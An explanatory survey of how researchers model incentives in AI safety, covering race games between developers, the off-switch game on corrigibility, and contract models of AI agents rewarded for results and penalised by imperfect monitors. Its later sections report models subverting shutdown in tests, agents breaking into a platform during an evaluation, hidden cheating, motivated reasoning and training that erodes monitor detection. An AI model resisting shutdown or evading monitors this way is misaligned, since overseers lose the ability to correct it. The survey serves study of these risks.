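# How researchers model the incentives of advanced AI systems and of the people who build them

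## Agents, incentives and games as modelling tools

In AI safety research, an incentive model is a simplified description of a situation, used to work out what each party has reason to do. The parties may be AI systems, the people who supervise them, the companies that build them, or governments. Most of the modelling tools come from economics and decision theory, where scholars developed them to study people, firms and states. Others come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their users and designers intend, use these models to decide what to train for, what to monitor and what to ask of companies and governments.

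Researchers need models largely because the systems that worry them most are more capable than any that exist today, and the safeguards have to be in place first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that nobody can have decisive evidence about the difficulty of alignment before sufficiently capable systems exist. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies such risks, state in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI.

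Existing systems provide evidence about how stronger ones will behave, but researchers have to judge how far it applies. UK AISI's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists three ways to guess how a powerful system will behave: extrapolate from current systems, calculate the best strategy for an agent with unlimited computing power, or do the same for an agent with limited computing power. The last two involve modelling. A model cannot replace the missing evidence, but building one requires researchers to write down their guess so that others can check it.

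### Agents, utility and reward

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) loosely describes agents as systems that pursue objectives, guided by models of the world. For example, a person who wants to be in New York buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. Modellers can use a weaker definition, in which an agent is anything they choose to treat as picking actions for their expected consequences. This can include a company or a state as well as a person or a program.

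To work out what an agent will pick, the modeller gives it a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it weighs each outcome's utility by its probability. The expected utility of an action A is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does A, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

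The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. Similarly, two people can agree that an AI catastrophe is the worst outcome but give opposite advice because they disagree about how much worse it is than the next-worst outcome.

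An incentive is a feature of the situation that makes an action better by the agent's own standard. With the original numbers, the expected value of leaving the umbrella is 10 times the probability of dry weather, so the walker has an incentive to take it only when rain is more likely than not. If the chance of rain drops from 60 to 40 per cent, the walker should switch from taking the umbrella to leaving it, even with the same preferences. Oversight and regulation are mostly meant to change behaviour in this way, by changing the agent's situation rather than what it wants.

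The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory as an account of how people ought to choose and says that it mispredicts many real choices. Whether AI systems have anything like a utility function is a separate dispute, and Carlsmith framed his argument about AI risk so that it does not depend on the answer.

An agent can also learn what to do without knowing any probabilities in advance. Barto describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the learner observes the state of its environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Training strengthens behaviour that tends to bring high reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation.

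Suppose a program faces the walker's choice every morning, and it rains on 60 per cent of days. The program's reward is 5 if it takes the umbrella, 0 if it leaves the umbrella and it rains, and 10 if it leaves the umbrella and the day is dry. With no forecast, the program averages 5 by always taking the umbrella and 4 by never taking it, so successful training should settle on always taking it. If the program can see a perfect forecast, it averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 by taking the umbrella only when rain is coming.

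Reward and utility are easy to confuse here because the same numbers serve for both. Reward is a score that trainers give the program to shape its behaviour. A utility function is an outsider's description of what the trained program acts as if it were seeking. A program with the forecast policy might be seeking dry clothes or high scores, or it might just have a habit, and nobody could tell which on ordinary mornings. The difference would show only in an unusual situation, such as the program finding a way to raise its score while getting soaked.

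### Two developers, two games

Game theory deals with situations in which each party has its own choices and may base them on what it expects the others to do. A company with a rival is in such a situation, unlike the walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella, since the chance of rain is the same either way. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are the utilities each player gets from every combination of strategies.

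Suppose two AI developers, A and B, choose at the same time whether to be careful or fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers follow a matrix that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for rival states.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being fast is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. So both are fast and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

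This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, and Albert Tucker named it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In Tucker's version, the police question two suspects separately, and each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The outcome in which both developers go fast is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither developer gains by changing its own strategy alone. As the example shows, an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

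In a variant of this game, the only change is that a developer who goes fast alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the accident it risks would hurt it too.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival is fast, A still does better by being fast, since 1 is more than 0. If its rival is careful, A now does better by being careful, since 3 is more than 2. Neither player has a dominant strategy any more, and the game has two equilibria: both are careful, or both are fast. Both players prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

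A's best choice now depends on q, the probability it assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3q if it is careful and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it is fast, so A should be careful if q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from being fast is 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is 1 more than the 3q from being careful, whatever the value of q.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on the payoffs beyond their order. The order determines which game the players are in, but not whether they will manage to cooperate. If going fast alone were worth 2.9, for example, this would still be an assurance game, but A would have to be about 91 per cent sure that B would be careful before it made sense for A to be careful too.

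The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides have a reason to break any agreement they sign, so someone has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that in an assurance game, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and that the hard part is verification. People disagree about which game AI developers or states are really playing. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on how the expected gain from getting ahead compares with the harm that haste does to everyone.

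Repetition can also help players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. If they care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last, the threat of retaliation can keep them both cooperating. If they know which round is last, cooperation fails. They have no retaliation to fear in that round, so they will defect in it whatever happened before. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues caution that the standard result for repeated games fits AGI poorly, because AGI arrives only once and its arrival ends the game.

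### Prediction, dependence and design

Predicting behaviour is the most demanding use of a model, and the evidence that models can do it is mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a stylised race. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

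Players were not significantly more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although the researchers had registered a prediction that they would be. A separate measure of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move, since people tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. Those who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than those in front. Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model whose players respond to each other in this way, and it reproduces the broad pattern. But they picked its strategies after seeing the data, and the best fit needs a lot of random noise, so the model still needs to be tested on new players.

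AI systems may not play as people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on the same race played by frontier language models, whose policies were more extreme than those of humans. It also points out that Unsafe strictly dominates Safe within any single round, because the penalty comes only when the race ends. The whole race is not a simple case of dominance, though it would look like one from the payoffs of a single round.

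A model can be useful without predicting anyone's behaviour if it helps researchers find out what an outcome depends on. *To regulate or not* (2019) analyses a race for AI supremacy and finds that developers' interests conflict with society's only under specific conditions. In some long races, society would do better if developers took more risks. A reader can doubt the model's numbers and still accept that the effect of a safety rule depends on how long the race is likely to last. Abraham and colleagues likewise examine the assumptions behind their own result. It could change if latecomers profit from the leader's work, if one country can push the risks onto others, or if haste leads to small accidents and a public backlash that slows the leader down. Researchers can look for evidence on each of these possibilities.

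The remaining use is to design rules. Economists call this field mechanism design. It starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. If a regulator in the prisoner's dilemma above imposes a fine worth 1.5 on every developer who goes fast, going fast yields 2.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a fast one. Being careful still yields 3 and 0, so it becomes the dominant strategy.

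However, the design depends on accurate estimates of the payoffs. If going fast alone is really worth 6, a developer that does so still gets 4.5 after the fine, and each developer will want to go fast whenever the other is careful. This is the game of chicken, which *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, uses to represent brinkmanship.

Models also place the players at different levels. The umbrella program is a single AI in an environment. Other models set an AI against its overseers, developers against each other, or states against each other. Some cover a whole society, where interdependence among many actors may explain an outcome that nobody chose. A model at one level usually holds the others fixed. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, treat each country as one player that directs its companies, so their game cannot represent a company that defies its government.

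### What the UK institute wants from economists

UK AISI presented its agenda to outside researchers in an August 2025 post, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, as part of a fund for alignment research. Much of the work AISI requests is existing economic theory with a convenient assumption removed.

One group of problems concerns what an AI will choose to reveal. Economists have models of a sender who chooses information to manipulate a receiver, but most of these models keep the sender's utility function fixed. Overseers can retrain an AI in response to what it tells them, and an AI that knows this may want to avoid the change. The institute asks how this knowledge would affect debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

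Another question concerns actions that nobody foresaw. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that an employer who does not know everything a worker might do should use a linear contract, in which pay rises in a straight line with output. He assumed that the worker could not do the employer severe harm, for example through sabotage. Such actions are a concern with a capable AI, so the institute wants to know which arrangement is best without that assumption, when lowering the chance of harm also makes the system less useful.

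The agenda also covers how agents with limited reasoning behave, particularly when the overseer is much more limited than the AI, and how agents make commitments. AI systems may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than human ones. That could help them cooperate, but it could also help an AI collude with the system meant to monitor it. Some standard equilibrium concepts exclude threats and promises that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. The institute suspects these concepts are too narrow for players who can bind themselves.

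Some of this work now has grant funding. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the fund's first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications across many disciplines. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whose project includes "memory design". Developers can build an AI to remember or to forget, and either choice may change its incentives.

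### Three questions for any model

Asking who the players are is a useful first step. Leaving a party out means assuming that it will not react. The game of careful and fast developers, for example, leaves out regulators, customers and any AI with aims of its own.

Readers should next check what the modeller assumes the players want. Changing one payoff from 4 to 2 turned a dilemma into a problem of trust, so readers should look for the evidence behind each payoff that decides the result.

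The last question is what the players know. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and view of the risks. In an assurance game without this shared understanding, two developers who would both prefer to be careful may still go fast, because neither knows what the other intends. For an AI, the most important thing to know may be whether it is in training or under observation, since this can determine whether it has an incentive to behave well only while someone is watching.

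## The off-switch game between a human and an assistant

An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether an AI could have its own reason to be corrigible, without a special rule requiring it. The assistant in their model wants whatever the human wants, but is unsure what that is.

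The model is an assistance game. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell defined assistance games as those in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn it from the human. He gave the example of a robot that watches someone wash their face and then get a coffee. A robot that copied the person's apparent goals would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas an assistant would have the coffee ready while the person was still washing.

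### Why a rational human is worth asking

In the off-switch game, the assistant considers a single action worth U to the human. It knows how likely each value of U is, but not the actual value. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by telling the human its plan and waiting. If it defers, the human, who knows U, allows the action or presses the switch. Both players receive the same payoff.

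| | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant defers | U | 0 |
| Assistant acts at once | U | U |
| Assistant switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, whatever U turns out to be, so its average cannot be less than the average of either:

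$$E[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring. The right side is the best the assistant can do alone, by acting or by switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action when U is −20. The assistant expects the action to be good, but still gains 4 by deferring.

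The assistant gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the assistant would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this contrast to explain why their assistant treats a human at the switch differently from a lightning strike.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × 20 × q, or 8 − 12q. Acting is still worth 4, so the assistant defers only when q is below one third.

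An assistant that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance that the human will make a mistake is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that not asking is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

They also study a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the assistant's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

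$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because the human's decisions follow U, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. Deferring is more attractive when the assistant is more uncertain about U and when the human's decisions follow U more closely.

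If designers made the assistant as uncertain as possible, it could not tell which actions are worth proposing. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced the assistant's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the assistant knows something the human does not

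The original game assumes the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant can have reason to bypass the switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs.

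| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects an average of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects +2. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any question is about modern code, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The four equally likely cases yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies.

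The assistant's questions are informative because it doesn't ask when it has legacy code. If it could tell the human which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. But giving the human more information, or the assistant more ways to communicate, can also make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant always defers, but almost never does once it can send one more kind of message.

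Bypassing the human in these examples raises her expected payoff, so the assistant is not acting against her. Whether it is guaranteed to defer depends on what each of them knows. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of her information. They are still concerned that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff could harm her.

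### Learning what the human wants from her choices

None of these games models how the assistant learns about the human's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) added that step. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here, the message is a list of the human's past choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The assistant uses these choices to work out which utility functions she might have and how likely each is. It then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her.

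The human in this model has bounded rationality, meaning she tends to pick the better option but may mix up two that are close in value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an earlier reformulation, uses a more severely irrational human who always picks the worse option. With that human, deferring in the worked example would be worth −4.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human with bounded rationality. Whether an uncertain assistant does best by deferring depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's errors. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while those that kept a range of possibilities sometimes did.

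Asking can also have drawbacks, such as taking up the human's time. An assistant with no uncertainty will then never ask, even if the human is perfectly rational. In the worked example, asking a rational human gains 4, so the assistant should stop asking if the drawbacks of each question outweigh that gain.

People also face options that they cannot rank. Suppose a new recipe scores 6 for taste and 2 for health, and the old one scores 3 and 4. Someone who gives taste a weight of w and health a weight of 1 − w prefers the new recipe if w is above 0.4. If w moves above and below 0.4 from day to day, her preference will keep changing, even though she misjudges neither taste nor health.

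Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that if an assistant's designers make a person choose when she finds neither option better, her reversals look like errors. She then appears to have bounded rationality even though she is rational, and an assistant with no uncertainty will never defer to her. They propose allowing incomplete preferences, so that people can answer that neither option is better. The assistant then learns a separate utility function for each standard people use to compare the options.

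With this change, no other move beats deferring to a rational human. This result is weaker than the original because, when one recipe is tastier and the other healthier, the model does not rank the assistant's moves. The assistant is therefore allowed to ask but has no positive reason to.

### Does the uncertainty last?

An assistant that learns from the human becomes less uncertain over time, so it has less reason to defer. Suppose new evidence raises the probability that the action is good from 0.8 to 0.99. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so the assistant defers only if the human's error rate, q, is below about 2 per cent. When the probability was 0.8, it would have deferred at error rates of up to a third.

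Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result treats the human's decision as the assistant's only source of information about U. An assistant with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. In the original example, an assistant that could discover U by itself without reducing its payoff would expect 8 from doing so, which equals the value of deferring to a perfect human and exceeds the value of deferring to one who sometimes makes mistakes.

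One reply is that overriding the human would do no harm, because the assistant has by assumption correctly learned what she wants and so overrides her only when she is about to make a mistake by her own standards. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a dispute about whether it is an advantage or a flaw that the assistant treats shutdown only as evidence about what people want. The answer depends largely on whether the assistant's beliefs can be trusted.

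Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an assistant could know the human's preferences exactly but be missing a fact that she knows, and so plan something she knows would be disastrous. People would then still have a reason to keep the switch, but only while they know relevant things that the AI does not. Garber and colleagues' results suggest that this reason would weaken as AI systems became better informed than the people overseeing them.

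### When the assistant's beliefs are wrong

Uncertainty helps only if the possibilities the assistant considers include the true one. An assistant that thinks U is either 10 or 30 is uncertain, but it has no reason to wait, because it thinks the action is good either way. If the human reaches for the switch, the assistant can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models this problem. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the type of assistance game on which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based their model. In Carey's model, the assistant can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows the value of θ, while the assistant considers both values equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which causes the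 assistant to calculate the value of the risky path as 2 + 52θ.

The faulty assistant thinks the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so it takes that path whatever the human says, and learning θ does not help. Disaster follows in 5 per cent of games, and the average loss from it is 2.5 per game. Since no game can yield more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command does not help either, because the faulty assistant also prefers the risky path to shutting down.

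The human does better if the designers hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown command. She can order the safe path and shut the assistant down if it takes the other one, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty assistant will take the risky path if it can do so by a route on which nobody can give the command. Carey also tried rewarding the assistant for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward that exactly offset its loss from shutting down failed once avoiding the switch brought even a slight benefit.

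The assistant could be given a broader set of possibilities, but Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable. Benavoli and colleagues respond that approximate methods still do better than ignoring uncertainty. That is a fair answer about computation, but a good approximation to the wrong set of possibilities would still fail in Carey's example. An off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake they do not know about, which is also when deference based on uncertainty is least reliable.

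Carey therefore recommends making shutdown depend on something smaller, such as one module that engineers can verify. Others have since proposed giving shutdown a separate, higher priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy a standard list of five corrigibility criteria across all environments that have an off switch and a way to tamper with rewards. It instead proposes several rewards ranked in strict order, with safety ahead of the task.

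The December paper by Benavoli and colleagues reaches a similar design. If obeying a shutdown command earned a bonus of 100 and each task were worth 30, completing four tasks would be worth more than obeying. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer compare one task with another. In their design, the assistant therefore compares options first by whether they comply with the command, and considers their value for the task only when they tie on compliance. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a system. They also leave out time, so their model does not cover an assistant that gives up some value now to control the switch later.

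### Can training produce such an assistant?

The off-switch game starts with an assistant that already has the right objective. Developers have to train such an assistant, and their usual methods were not designed to make a model uncertain about what people want. Benavoli and colleagues describe a common method for language models, in which people choose between two answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its predictions to adjust the language model. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed from the start because people usually have no way to say that the two answers are incomparable.

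Tests of language models give further reason for doubt. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is meant to take precedence. These results show that ordinary training had not made deference reliable, though they do not show what the models were aiming for.

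In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool and said that building them into the systems of 2021 would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. The methods available then could not track uncertainty about human goals well enough in a system capable of posing such a risk. He recommended heavy investment in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests also testing ways to make AI systems corrigible without relying on uncertainty about rewards.

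## Contract models of an AI that is rewarded for results and penalised when caught

The assistant in the off-switch game wants whatever the human wants. Economists have long studied the opposite case, in which one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, that has its own aims. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. Economists call the problem adverse selection when the builder knows something the homeowner does not, such as how long the job takes, and moral hazard when the builder can do something the homeowner will not see, such as skipping a coat of primer.

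If the principal could see everything the agent did, the contract could penalise every shortcut. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes another solution, in which the principal sells the project to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps whatever the project earns, so it bears any losses from its own bad decisions. Usually neither is possible, so the principal pays for results, checks some of the work and penalises any shortcuts it finds. Developers often train AI agents similarly, rewarding finished tasks and penalising rule violations that a monitor detects.

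### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule, the principal detects violations with probability p, and the penalty is F. The agent expects to lose pF by breaking the rule, so it has no incentive to do so when

$$pF \ \ge\ g$$

If the gain is 2 and the penalty is 10, the principal has to detect at least 20 per cent of violations. If detection falls to 10 per cent, the average penalty per violation is only 1, and the principal has to raise the penalty for each detected violation to 20. At a detection rate of one in a thousand, that penalty has to be 2,000.

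The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968, in his work on crime, that large penalties can replace frequent inspections. This works only up to a point with people, because they cannot pay more than they own and may refuse a job that exposes them to ruinous fines. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that these limits need not apply to an AI, because its developer sets the size of the penalties in training.

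In these models, rare, random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives any attempt to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty is large enough to deter every type.

The size of the penalty matters most when a task cannot be done honestly. If such a task is worth 10 and the only penalty for cheating is losing that 10, an agent that stops gets 0. One that cheats gets 10 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of detection, and this is more than 0 unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden identify this as one of the failures behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. One remedy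 is to give credit for stopping. If 70 per cent of cheating is detected, cheating yields 3 on average, so any credit above 3 makes stopping the better choice.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares several such remedies. Taking away the reward for detected cheating can lead an AI to work honestly on tasks it can solve, if honest work takes little enough effort. On tasks it cannot solve, the same penalty favours hidden cheating over open cheating whenever the effort of hiding is a smaller loss to the AI than the penalty it avoids. A drop in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that an AI has become honest.

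If cheating never earned anything, the AI would do better to work honestly or give up, but developers would need a score that cheating cannot raise. They could also reward honest reports of failure. But Hochberg calculates that when cheating takes little effort and is hard to detect, this reward has to be almost as large as the reward for success. An AI would then have a reason to report failure on tasks it could have solved with some effort.

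Raising the penalty may also do little under a common training method called GRPO. The AI attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. GRPO measures each attempt by its distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four attempts score 10 and a fifth, which breaks a rule, scores −10. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 8, so the four count as +0.5 each and the fifth as −2. If the fifth scored −90 instead, the average would be −10 and the standard deviation 40, and the attempts would still count as +0.5 and −2.

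*TAP* (2026) tested this by making penalties four or eight times larger. The agent could act at once, which usually went well but occasionally caused harm, or check first, which would avoid the harm. In the risky cases, most attempts still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked first. The compliance condition assumes that a penalty ten times larger deters ten times as much, but that does not hold for an AI trained this way. *TAP* proposes a training method that gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

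### Training against an imperfect monitor

The compliance condition also treats the detection rate as fixed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for long-lived personal AI agents, makes the same simplification and leaves agents that adapt to the checks for later work. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers what happens when training changes the detection rate.

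Baum's agent earns positive reward for accomplishing a mission and negative reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training that optimises reward can favour breaking a safety rule if doing so yields more expected reward than following it, after penalties. Suppose again that the gain is 2 and the penalty is 10, and that the monitor first catches 40 per cent of violations. The expected penalty is 4, which is more than the gain, so training discourages violations. If further training makes the agent better at avoiding detection and the rate falls to 15 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 1.5, and the same rewards and penalties encourage violations.

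The developer can respond with a better monitor. If it catches 30 per cent of violations, the AI again earns more reward by following the rules, but more training may bring the detection rate back down. Baum calls this a cat-and-mouse game, and warns that even one loss may be too many if the AI could cause major harm. Gans and Holden's result suggests that developers could escape this cycle where the AI can neither erase the evidence nor predict audits. But they would have to know that both conditions hold for an agent more capable than any they have tested.

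According to Baum, reward optimisation can also affect how an agent interprets rules. An agent told not to email customers might infer that the company does not want them disturbed, and so not phone them either, or it might treat the rule as an obstacle and consider only the penalty for breaking it.

Baum finds that reward can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent builds a case for a conclusion it already has an incentive to reach. This can happen even if nobody scores the reasoning. If the agent concludes that "this case is an exception" and therefore takes a high-scoring action, training strengthens both the reasoning and the action.

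*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides some evidence for this. A second language model rated the reasoning of models in training from 1 to 5 for how genuine it was. On every task, the models used more motivated reasoning as training progressed to justify behaviour that contradicted the written principles they had been given.

Developers also train models directly to behave well. Baum doubts that this is enough, because an agent that can distinguish this alignment training from its task training can learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training. It may then explain a rule correctly when asked but still break it during a task.

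The analysis shows what reward optimisation favours, but not whether trained systems pursue reward. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that trial-and-error training produces systems that act as though they still sought what earned reward in training. He is describing the mechanism that makes their behaviour predictable, without claiming that they have human-like intent.

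Baum proposes that under a safe training method, more training should make the AI safer. Rewarding results and penalising detected violations can fail this standard, since training may improve evasion faster than compliance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes one attempt at a different method, the "Scientist AI". LawZero, a nonprofit, wants to build a system that makes honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have nothing to gain from breaking a rule, because it would have no goals to advance.

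### What contracts and rewards leave out

In the models so far, the principal knows which actions to forbid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the fact that real contracts never list them all. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what happens. For example, a promise to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if there is a hurricane or the peas are rotten.

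Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. A program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable. They advise designers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

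Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong incentives on the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. The best reward is therefore sometimes a weaker one. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. A self-driving car may likewise need a smaller reward for speed if its designers cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers.

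People also manage with incomplete contracts because they share norms that fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she would feel bad about it.

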